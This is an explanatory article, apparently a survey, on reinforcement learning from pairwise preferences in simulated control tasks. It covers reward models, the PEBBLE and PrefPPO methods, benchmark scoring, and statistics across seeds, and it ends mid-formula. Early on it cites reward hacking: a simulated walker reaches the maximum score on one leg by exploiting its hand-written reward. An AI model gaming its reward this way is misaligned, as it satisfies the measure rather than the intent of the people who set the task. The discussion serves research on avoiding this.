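# Reinforcement learning from human preferences on continuous-control benchmarks: average return, variance across runs and robustness to poor feedback

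## How an agent learns control from pairwise preferences

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, from judgements about which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. In continuous control, the agent typically drives a simulated body, such as a two-legged walker or an arm that has to open a drawer, and its actions are continuous quantities like the force at each joint. The term overlaps with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), best known from training large language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the wider term because it also includes corrections, advice and other feedback, but many authors use the two names interchangeably.

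In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state at each time step, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network. The simulator then moves to a new state and outputs a number, the reward for that step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return.

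### Why replace the reward with comparisons

A designer has to write that reward, and the obvious choices often go wrong. A reward given only on success may be too rare for the agent to learn from. Designers then add smaller rewards for progress, but the agent may collect those without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes a mild case, in which a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. An agent trained on 200 human comparisons instead of that reward walked on both legs.

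An agent can learn from demonstrations, but few people could show a four-legged robot how to move its joints. *PrefO2O* (2026) similarly argues that a comparison requires only a relative judgement, while a demonstration has to specify each action. People could also score the agent's behaviour numerically, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in continuous control.

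An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone can watch in full. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions, then fitted a model to those judgements to score the rest. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that had no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons gathered in under an hour.

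Benchmark tasks have a true reward. Researchers hide it from the agent and use it to score the finished policy. Very often, they also use it to generate the preference labels.

### The loop

The agent acts in the simulator under its current policy, and the program stores each transition: the state, the action, the next state and the reward predicted by the current reward model. Periodically, the program takes short segments from this record and asks a labeller to compare them in pairs. It then refits the reward model on all the labels so far and trains the policy on the revised reward. As the policy changes, it produces new segments to compare. Christiano and colleagues ran the acting, labelling and fitting in parallel, while PEBBLE alternates between them.

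The reward model needs new labels throughout training because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. A walker that has not yet learned to stand produces clips of falling and twitching, and a reward model fitted only to those clips has no examples of walking to learn from. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, the model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

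In its robotics experiments, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected a quarter of the labels from the untrained policy and the rest at a falling rate, which had halved by the two-millionth step. PEBBLE collects labels in evenly spaced sessions. On its Walker task, a session takes place every 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes, and collects 140 labels, so ten sessions use up the budget of 1,400.

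N segments make N(N−1)/2 pairs (*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, 2026), so even 1,000 segments give 499,500 pairs, far too many to label. The program therefore has to choose which pairs to ask about. It can draw them at random or look for pairs on which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, also describes a rule that spreads the questions over dissimilar segments.

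Segment length is a compromise. Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips on the robotics tasks, or 15 to 60 steps. Longer clips gave them more information per clip but less per frame, while people needed time just to work out what was happening in very short ones. PEBBLE uses 50 steps for locomotion and 10 for manipulation.

The labeller then picks the better segment, declares a tie, or answers that the two cannot be compared. If they cannot be compared, the program discards the pair. Otherwise it stores the pair with two numbers: (1, 0) if the first segment won, (0, 1) if the second did, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. A human labeller watches two video clips before answering. The simplest simulated labeller adds up the hidden true reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the labeller is a vision-language model, which takes in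 images as well as text and judges scenes of a simulated robotic arm.

### From labels to a reward

The reward model is a small neural network that takes a state and an action and returns one number. No label ever states what that number should be. The link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns the scores of two competitors into the probability that one beats the other. (Chess ratings work on the same principle.) Here a segment's score is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. Writing $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first is

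$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 12 over the first segment and 10 over the second, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, because it depends only on the difference between the sums.

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly that prediction fits the label. With $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ for the label's two numbers, the loss on one pair is

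$$-\mu_1 \ln \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu_2 \ln \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]$$

The loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13, if the labeller preferred the first segment, and −ln 0.12, about 2.13, if the labeller preferred the second. A tie gives a loss of 1.13. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two sums are equal. Refitting adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the stored labels.

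A single label pushes on the difference between the two sums with a strength equal to the gap between the label and the prediction. In the example, that gap is 0.12 when the label agrees with the prediction and 0.88 when it disagrees, so a surprising label pushes about seven times as hard as an expected one. This helps when the surprising label is right and does harm when it is wrong.

Each label applies to a whole segment and doesn't identify which steps led to the preference. If two 50-step segments have total rewards of 12 and 10, their average rewards per step are 0.24 and 0.20. The reward model has to infer how much each step contributed from many labels. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, state-action pairs that appear often in preferred segments end up with high rewards. The learned reward can guide the agent more smoothly than a reward that arrives only at the end.

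Preference labels do not fully determine the reward function. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction, since the two segments have equal length. Perfectly consistent labels also leave the scale undetermined, because the loss keeps falling as the gap in predicted reward between preferred and rejected segments widens. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before the agent trained on them. PEBBLE passes the network's output through a tanh function, which keeps the reward for each step between −1 and 1.

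Using the Bradley–Terry model also means assuming that labellers often make mistakes on close pairs but almost never on lopsided ones, whereas people make mistakes on easy comparisons too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.88 to 0.84, and it caps the loss on any one clear-cut label at 3.0. Kaufmann and colleagues review more fundamental objections. People may judge a clip by how far each move falls short of the best available one rather than by the sum of its rewards, and their judgement of a moment may depend on what came before it in ways that a reward for a single state and action cannot express.

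### Several reward models at once

In practice the reward model is an ensemble of networks that all predict the same reward. Christiano and colleagues used three. They fitted each one to its own sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, then normalised the three outputs and averaged them. PEBBLE also uses three networks. With only a few hundred labels, each network will make some errors of its own, and averaging reduces their effect.

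The ensemble also helps choose which pairs to ask about. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions varied most. If the three predictions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 for another, the program selects the first. PEBBLE by default selects pairs with high entropy, meaning that the predicted probability is close to one half. The two rules can favor different pairs. If all three networks predict 0.5, entropy is at its maximum but the predictions don't vary, and the pair may simply be a tie. Ideally the program would choose the question expected to improve the agent most, but that is impractical to compute, so both rules are rough approximations.

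### Training on a reward that keeps moving

Each refit of the reward model changes the agent's task, but standard algorithms assume a fixed reward function. Most of them learn an estimate of future return alongside the policy, and that estimate goes out of date when the reward changes. A policy that has converged on behaviour that scored well under the old reward may also explore too little to find what scores well under the new one.

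Christiano and colleagues responded by choosing algorithms that learn from fresh data. For the robotics tasks they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). TRPO gathers a batch of experience with the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better than that policy's average, and makes them more likely. A cap on the average distance between the old and new action probabilities keeps each update small. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust only one setting, the bonus for varied actions, because TRPO can explore too little on its own when the reward changes.

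Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later algorithm, replaces the cap with clipping. With a clip range of 0.2, once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as it was under the old policy, making it even more likely does not increase the objective further in that update.

TRPO and PPO are on-policy, which means they train only on data from the current policy and then discard it. Outdated rewards therefore have little chance to affect later training. These methods need a great deal of simulation, and Lee and colleagues argue in the PEBBLE paper that such slow learning also wastes labels.

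PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, whichever version of the policy produced them. Its critic, a second network, estimates the return that follows from an action. Each update moves that estimate towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next state. SAC counts randomness in the policy as part of that value, which encourages exploration. Reusing stored rewards becomes a problem after the reward model has been refit several times, because the buffer then holds rewards from different versions of the model, and two nearly identical transitions may have quite different rewards.

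*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this fault in another setting, where cooperating agents receive extra rewards whose weights change during training. The buffer holds 5,000 episodes, so every batch can mix rewards computed with past weights from across those episodes, and the learner averages over contradictory goals. The extra rewards were only about 5% as large as the base reward, so their size does not explain the failure. PEBBLE has to deal with the same mechanism, although this evidence comes from a different kind of task.

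After each refit of the reward model, PEBBLE uses the new model to recompute every reward in the buffer. This takes some computing, but no new labels or simulation. Ibarz and colleagues had already used this method on Atari games in 2018, and *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) uses it with a language model as the labeller. Relabelling corrects only the buffer, so the critic's weights still reflect the previous reward until they have been updated enough times.

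PEBBLE's other addition is an exploration phase before the first label. An untrained policy moves at random, so its clips look alike and a labeller can say little about them. PEBBLE therefore spends its first 10,000 steps exploring with an intrinsic reward, $\log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$, where $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state $s$ among the states in the buffer. The reward is larger for states further from those the agent has already seen. The labeller's first comparisons then cover a wider range of behaviour. The exploratory transitions also stay in the buffer, and once a reward model exists, PEBBLE relabels them and trains the policy on them too, which an on-policy learner cannot do.

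Preference PPO (PrefPPO), a re-implementation of the 2017 method with PPO as the learner, is the usual baseline for comparison with PEBBLE. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues describe both methods as a single procedure that empties the buffer after each round if the learner is on-policy, and they give both the exploration phase. In the PEBBLE paper, the main version of Preference PPO had no exploration phase and chose its questions by disagreement, while PEBBLE used entropy. Because the set-up of Preference PPO varies, a performance gap between the two methods is not always due solely to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning.

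These designs date from 2017 and 2021, but current work still builds on them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) adds its method for unreliable labellers to PEBBLE, using SAC as the underlying learning algorithm. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* also trains its simulated arm with SAC and alternates between updating the reward and the policy. In the offline variant, described in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, with labels on some of it, and gathers no new experience.

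### Runs and seeds

A run is one complete training, from random initial weights to a final policy. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and the agent produced by one run to a single animal. Agents from the same algorithm differ because they start with different weights and then train on different data. Learning from preferences adds two more sources of variation, the initial weights of the reward networks and the choice of pairs. An early difference in behaviour can also lead to different clips, labels and rewards.

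A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. Training the same code ten times, with seeds 0 to 9, makes ten runs. The simulator can have its own seed. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to repeat but does not guarantee an identical result. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses seed 0 throughout but does not claim that its distributed computations are bit-for-bit repeatable. The same paper counts training that resumes from a saved checkpoint as part of the same run, however many times it was interrupted. The three networks of an ensemble also belong to one run, since they share one policy, one stream of clips and one label budget. Ten test episodes with the same trained policy still measure a single run.

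## The benchmark tasks and how performance is scored

Most published scores come from three collections of simulated tasks: the robot tasks in OpenAI Gym, the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. All three run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and collide. In most preference experiments the agent receives positions, angles and velocities as a list of numbers. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues left out camera images and rare rewards because both add difficulties that have little to do with the preference labels. Offline studies train on recorded behaviour, often from the D4RL datasets.

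### Three families of tasks

The Gym tasks are the oldest. Christiano and colleagues used eight of them in 2017, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged robot called Ant run. The rewards are simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, but they have no common scale. On Reacher the reward falls as the arm's tip gets farther from its target, while on Cheetah it rises with running speed, so returns on the two tasks can't be compared. A Gym score can be judged only against another agent's score on the same task.

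*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) made scores easier to read. Nearly every task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so the return on these tasks cannot exceed 1,000. On Cheetah, a two-legged runner, the reward is the forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, with a floor of 0 and a cap of 1. Running at a steady 6 metres per second therefore earns 600. Walker's reward combines an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. The agent observes 17 numbers on Cheetah and 24 on Walker, and controls six joints on each. The suite is now part of a larger software package, *dm_control* (2020), and includes a four-legged Quadruped added after the 2018 paper.

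A good return is close to 1,000 on some tasks and well below it on others. After 100 million steps, D4PG, the strongest agent Tassa and colleagues tested, averaged 983 on Walker-walk and 840 on Walker-run. The full 1,000 is often out of reach because the agent earns little while getting into position. On Acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent must swing upright, D4PG never passed 600, and Tassa and colleagues thought this was probably close to the limit.

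D4PG already scored 983 on Walker-walk in 2018, which leaves little room for a better final return, so comparisons on this task mostly show how few labels or steps a method needs. Researchers who study ordinary reinforcement learning have started to drop such tasks. For example, *V-Simba* (2026), which covers control from camera images, excludes the suite's easy tier and tests on 18 medium and hard tasks.

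*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) contains 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm. In Button Press the arm presses a button, and in Sweep Into it sweeps a puck into a hole. At each step the agent receives 39 numbers. Eighteen give the gripper's position, how far it is open, and the position and orientation of up to two objects. Another 18 repeat those measurements from the previous step, and the last three give the goal's position. The agent outputs four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for its fingers. Episodes last 500 steps in the original set-up, a limit that *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) still uses.

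### Success rate and return

Meta-World has a hand-written reward, which now runs from 0 to 10 per step, but its standard score is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the arm completes the task. Completing most tasks means bringing an object within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres. Preference papers generally use the success rate too. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024), for example, uses it on Meta-World and uses return on the Control Suite.

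Yu and colleagues chose success rate as their metric because reward values do not directly show whether a policy works. Suppose one arm hovers near the solution without ever succeeding and earns 6 per step for all 500 steps, for a return of 3,000. A second arm earns 2 per step for 400 steps, then completes the task and earns 10 per step for the last 100, for a return of 1,800. Success rate also discards information, because it counts a near miss the same as an arm that never moves.

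In preference learning, the simulated labeller compares segments by reward, but the reported score is success, so an agent could learn the labelled preferences perfectly and still fail the task. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some tasks, maximising Meta-World's original reward would never produce a high success rate.

### Why researchers hide a reward they already have

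Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per query on average. At four seconds each, 1,400 labels take about an hour and a half, so ten runs of each of four methods would take a person more than 60 hours. A simulated labeller uses the true reward to label pairs immediately and, if it is error-free, always gives the same pair the same label. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each robotics result with simulated labels, but made only one run per task with human labels.

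The hidden reward also provides a score that anyone can recompute. For behaviours with no reward function, such as the backflip, Christiano and colleagues could only describe the goal and show videos. B-Pref keeps the hidden reward but adds simulated labellers that make different kinds of mistakes, since a perfect labeller is unrealistic.

A high score shows that the agent recovered the benchmark's formula from comparisons, but not that a person would be satisfied with the result, as the one-legged Walker with its maximum score illustrates. Some parts of a formula may not be visible in a clip. The Gym tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties because labellers could not see them. Even their human labels stayed close to the benchmark. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, they instructed contractors to judge movement to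 the right first and use height as a tiebreaker. People applying their own standards might have wanted something else, which the benchmark's return would not have measured.

### Normalised return

To compare results across tasks and algorithms, Lee and colleagues divide by the score of a reference agent:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-trained agent}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the true reward}}$$

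If the preference-trained agent averages 720 on Walker and the reference averages 900, the normalised return is 0.80. On Meta-World, B-Pref uses the success rate instead.

The result can exceed 1. In the 2017 experiments, agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better on average than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may have been easier to learn from, because it assigned positive values to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

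A ratio above 1 can also come from a weak reference. On Walker-walk, Tassa and colleagues measured average returns of 311 for the A3C algorithm and 976 for DDPG, both trained on the true reward. A preference-trained agent with a return of 600 would score 1.93 against A3C and 0.61 against DDPG.

In the PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with SAC, and Preference PPO with PPO, training SAC and PPO on the true reward. This is a sensible way to measure what an algorithm loses when labels replace the reward, but it can hide differences between the algorithms. Suppose SAC reaches 950 and PEBBLE 855, while PPO reaches 700 and Preference PPO 630. Divided by the return of its own reference, each preference method has a normalised return of 0.90, even though PEBBLE earns 225 points more. Dividing both by SAC's return gives 0.90 for PEBBLE and 0.66 for Preference PPO.

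The reference also varies between runs. If three reference runs have returns of 950, 930 and 320, the last from an agent that never learned to walk, their mean is 733 and a preference-trained agent with a return of 720 scores 0.98. If the third run had reached 940, the same agent would score 0.77. An error bar based only on the spread of the preference-trained runs is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the reference.

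An untrained agent can have a normalised return above zero. If it earns 150 points for being upright some of the time and the reference return is 900, its normalised return is 0.17.

### Final, average and best scores

A learning curve plots performance against training steps, and there are several ways to reduce it to one number. For example, three agents might each train for a million steps. Agent A climbs steadily from 0 to 900 in the first 200,000 steps and stays there. Agent B takes all million steps to reach 900. Agent C climbs to 800 in the first 200,000 steps and stays there.

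| Agent | Final return | Return averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 810 |
| B | 900 | 450 |
| C | 800 | 720 |

B beats C and ties with A on final return, but C is far ahead of B on the average over training. The average favours fast learning, which is useful when simulation takes a lot of compute, while the final score describes the policy that someone would use. B-Pref reports normalised returns at convergence, when further training changes little. The PEBBLE paper plots whole learning curves and includes the exploration phase, so the method gains no advantage from uncounted steps.

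A third option is to report the best score reached at any point. Meta-World's original results, for example, are maximum success rates. The maximum is biased upwards because it selects lucky evaluations. If a policy has a true success rate of 50% and is no longer improving, its best result across 20 evaluations of ten episodes each will average about 79%.

Evaluation can also differ in how much randomness the policy keeps. Tassa and colleagues tested DDPG on ten separate episodes every 100,000 steps, with its exploration noise switched off. Christiano and colleagues plotted the average reward over five consecutive batches. TRPO collects those batches with a policy that still chooses actions partly at random, which can lower the measured return.

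### Episodes that end early

In the standard Gym versions of several tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues noticed that this gives the agent information about the task even when it never sees the reward.

The leak arises because preference labels don't determine the constant term in the predicted reward. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, adding 0.5 to the predicted reward at each step raises every policy's return by 500 and doesn't change which policy is best. If falling ends the episode, a policy that falls at step 50 gains 25 points, while one that stays up for all 1,000 steps gains 500. This creates a strong incentive to stay upright that doesn't come from the labels. Subtracting 0.5 instead creates an incentive to fall early.

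Early endings give the agent guidance beyond the labels, so Christiano and colleagues removed them from the Gym tasks and added a penalty to the true reward for leaving the allowed range. The agent had to learn about that penalty from the labels. Control Suite tasks have no terminal states, so they don't need this change. Gym scores from experiments that kept the early endings are not comparable with the 2017 scores.

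### Tuning for each task

Tassa and colleagues kept each algorithm's settings the same on every task and noted that tuning for each task separately should give better scores. Preference experiments often tune separately. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues optimised all settings of all algorithms for each environment. PEBBLE uses a learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the agent's networks, of 0.001 on Cheetah, 0.0005 on Walker and 0.0001 on Quadruped.

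Some of the tuned settings determine how labels are collected. For Preference PPO on Meta-World, B-Pref lists four possible intervals between labelling sessions and five possible numbers of queries per session. Trying all 20 combinations once would use 20 runs' worth of labels, but the label budget in a published result covers only one run. Choosing the best combination also requires the true reward, which someone teaching a new behaviour would not have. Tuned scores are therefore likely to be higher than a first attempt on a new task would achieve.

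### Versions of a benchmark

Two papers can report results on a task with the same name but score it with different reward functions. McLean and colleagues traced this problem in Meta-World, where a new set of reward functions, V2, at some point overwrote the original set, V1. On the pick-and-place task, V1 rewards range from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step on success, while V2 rewards range from 0 to 10. Later papers compared scores from the two versions as if they were the same.

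Mixing results from V1 and V2 changed at least one published ranking. Soft Modularization and MOORE are methods for training one agent on many tasks at once. A 2024 comparison on ten Meta-World tasks reported success rates of 71.8% for Soft Modularization, measured on V1, and 88.7% for MOORE, measured on V2. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods on V2, Soft Modularization reached 84.9% and MOORE 83.2%, so MOORE's 17-point lead disappeared.

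Those experiments trained one agent on many tasks, where differences in reward scale between tasks are especially harmful. Preference experiments usually train on one task at a time, so scale may affect them less. However, they also use the reward to generate labels, and the same two clips could receive opposite labels under V1 and V2 because the two versions differ in shape as well as scale. A change in scale alone, such as multiplying every reward by 100, would not alter a perfect labeller's answers. *Meta-World+* lets users select either version. The "v3" in its current environment names does not refer to a third set of rewards.

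Success rates also depend on episode length. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) tested the hand-programmed policies that come with Meta-World. The policy for the Disassemble task succeeded 50% of the time with 150 steps per episode and 91% of the time with 200. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) rebuilds all 50 Meta-World tasks with a different robot arm and retuned rewards.

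The PEBBLE experiments also depart from the standard single-task set-up, which fixes the starting position and goal. Lee and colleagues randomised both to make the tasks more realistic, and used a reward function they describe only as new and normalised. Their success rates on Button Press or Sweep Into are therefore not directly comparable with results from the standard set-up.

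## Seeds, spread and confidence intervals in comparing methods

Two runs of the same method can end with very different returns even when the code, task and scoring rule are identical. Published comparisons between two methods use small samples, often three to ten runs each, so the gap between their averages may be partly or wholly due to chance. Error bars are meant to help readers judge this, but papers use several kinds, which differ greatly in width.

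### Four error bars from the same five runs

Suppose five runs of a method on Walker have average returns of 910, 880, 850, 820 and 340, the last from an agent that never learned to walk properly. Their mean, $\bar x$, is 760. The standard deviation measures how far the runs spread around it:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs and $x_i$ is the average return of run $i$. The result is 237. More runs make this estimate more precise but don't systematically shrink it, because the spread is a property of the method. Someone who plans to train a single agent and use it needs to know the standard deviation.

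The standard error, $s/\sqrt{n}$, measures the uncertainty of the mean. It is 106 in this example, and four times as many runs would roughly halve it.

A confidence interval comes with a stated rate. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean, the value that an unlimited number of runs would give. The usual formula is the t-interval:

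$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ widens the interval to account for how poorly a few runs estimate the standard deviation. For a 95% interval it is 12.7 with two runs, 4.3 with three, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The five Walker runs give 760 ± 294, so the interval extends to 1,054, above the task's maximum possible return of 1,000. The formula assumes that returns follow a bell curve, but these returns, from four good runs and one failure, don't appear to.

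The percentile bootstrap does not make that assumption. A program draws five returns from the original five with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the mean of the draw and repeats the process thousands of times. The 95% interval goes from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting means.

| Error bar for the five Walker runs | Range |
|---|---|
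| Mean ± one standard error | 654 to 866 |
| 95% percentile bootstrap | 544 to 886 |
| Mean ± one standard deviation | 523 to 997 |
| 95% t-interval | 466 to 1,054 |

The widest bar is 2.8 times as wide as the narrowest, so readers can't interpret a shaded band on a learning curve unless the caption says what it shows. With five runs, a band of one standard error on each side contains the true mean only about 63% of the time, even if returns are normally distributed. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard errors for its offline preference method. That band would contain the true mean about 88% of the time with five runs and 92% with ten.

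The bootstrap is also unreliable with few runs. With three runs, a resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of drawing the lowest one all three times. Because this is more than 2.5%, the "95%" interval for the mean always extends from the lowest run to the highest. If returns are symmetric around their true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

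### Combining runs and tasks

Researchers usually test a method on several tasks and want one overall number. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) proposed tools for this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, and preference-based RL researchers have since adopted them.

The stratified bootstrap handles $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each by resampling $N$ runs with replacement within each task, computing the overall score from all $MN$ values, and repeating. To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues trained one agent 200 times on 26 Atari games and drew thousands of smaller sets of runs from those 200. The percentile intervals had close to 95% coverage from about ten runs upward, and were too narrow with three. At ten runs per game, each interval used 260 scores. An interval for a single task with ten runs uses only ten scores, so the test gives less assurance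 about its coverage.

The interquartile mean (IQM) sorts all $K$ scores, drops the bottom and top quarters and averages the rest:

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{1}{K-2k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K-k} x_{(j)}, \qquad k=\lfloor K/4\rfloor$$

where $x_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest score. For the five Walker runs, $k$ is 1 and the IQM is 850. Agarwal and colleagues prefer it to the mean, which a few extreme scores can dominate, and to the median, which needs many more runs to give an equally narrow interval.

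The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of method X beats a run of method Y, averaged over tasks. Counting wins gives an estimate of it:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{W_m + \tfrac{1}{2}T_m}{N_X N_Y}$$

With $N_X$ runs of method X and $N_Y$ runs of method Y, each task has $N_X N_Y$ pairs of runs. X has the higher score in $W_m$ of the pairs on task $m$ and ties in $T_m$. Suppose a second method on Walker has returns of 800, 790, 780, 770 and 760. The first method wins 20 of the 25 pairs, so its probability of improvement is 0.80. It leads on IQM by 850 to 780 but trails on the mean by 760 to 780. A typical run of the first method is better, but its one failed run loses more return than the other four gain. The probability of improvement does not depend on the size of each win, and would still be 0.80 if the four good runs had each beaten the second method's best run by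 a single point.

### How many runs are enough

In the best-known demonstration of the problem, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, the Gym version of Cheetah, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

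Henderson and colleagues showed one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. Their example establishes that two such groups can appear to differ by chance, but not how often they do. A sound 5% test on the groups' final returns should report a false difference in about one case in 20. Averaging a test over every point of a learning curve doesn't add independent evidence, since all those points come from the same ten runs.

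Henderson and colleagues also found that the number of runs needed depends on the algorithm and the task. Five runs of TRPO on Hopper gave a mean of 2,965 and a bootstrap interval from 2,854 to 3,076. Five runs of DDPG on HalfCheetah gave a mean of 5,037 and an interval from 3,664 to 6,574. To judge whether a sample is large enough, they multiplied its scores by 1.25 and counted how often a bootstrap simulation detected the change.

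They also found that results depend on the implementation, a source of error that running more seeds can't reveal. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network and settings, had average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. A new method could therefore easily beat one implementation of its baseline and lose to another.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect on published rankings four years later. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. The uncertainty in median scores became small only with 50 to 100 runs, well above the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly considered safe. They also compared an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed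 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 to establish a 10% improvement, but they needed far fewer using the IQM.

The same paper re-examined nine algorithms on six Control Suite tasks. Eight of the algorithms had been claimed to outperform at least one of the others. Most of the algorithms had heavily overlapping confidence intervals, and most did not consistently rank above those they had supposedly improved on. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the reported gains were spurious.

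More recent figures come from Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for agents that must keep a safety cost low while earning reward. Fast simulation let them run 20 seeds of each of eight algorithms on eight tasks. They expressed half the width of the 95% interval as a percentage of the mean:

| Seeds | Average half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% of the mean |
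| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

An interval of ±22% around a mean return of 700 runs from about 550 to 850. The interval shrank by a factor of four between two and five seeds, while the square root of $n$ alone would shrink it by a factor of only 1.6. Most of the early narrowing in a t-interval comes from its multiplier, which falls as seeds are added. The averages include costs as well as rewards, and percentages become large when a cost is close to zero, so the figure for returns alone might be lower.

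The benefit of more seeds varied by task. With ten seeds, the half-width of the confidence interval was around 5% on the two easiest tasks but still around 30% on three others. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three because the first three runs had similar results by chance, which a researcher could not have detected from those runs alone.

All three studies trained agents on the true reward. Preference learning has more sources of randomness, so the studies' run counts are more likely to be too low for it than too high.

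### A gap of 188 points

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), five runs on Walker averaged 633 with a standard deviation of 153 under one kind of wrong label, and five runs averaged 822 with a standard deviation of 115 under another. The averages differ by 188 points before rounding.

Error bars of one standard deviation overlap (480 to 786 and 706 to 937), but bars of one standard error don't (565 to 702 and 770 to 873). Li and colleagues give standard deviations in their table and draw standard errors on their learning curves, so the same kind of gap can look doubtful in the table and clear on the curves.

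Neither pair of bars settles the matter. The relevant interval is the one for the difference, and Welch's formula gives it without assuming that both methods have the same spread:

$$\bar x_A - \bar x_B \pm t_\nu \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

$$\nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

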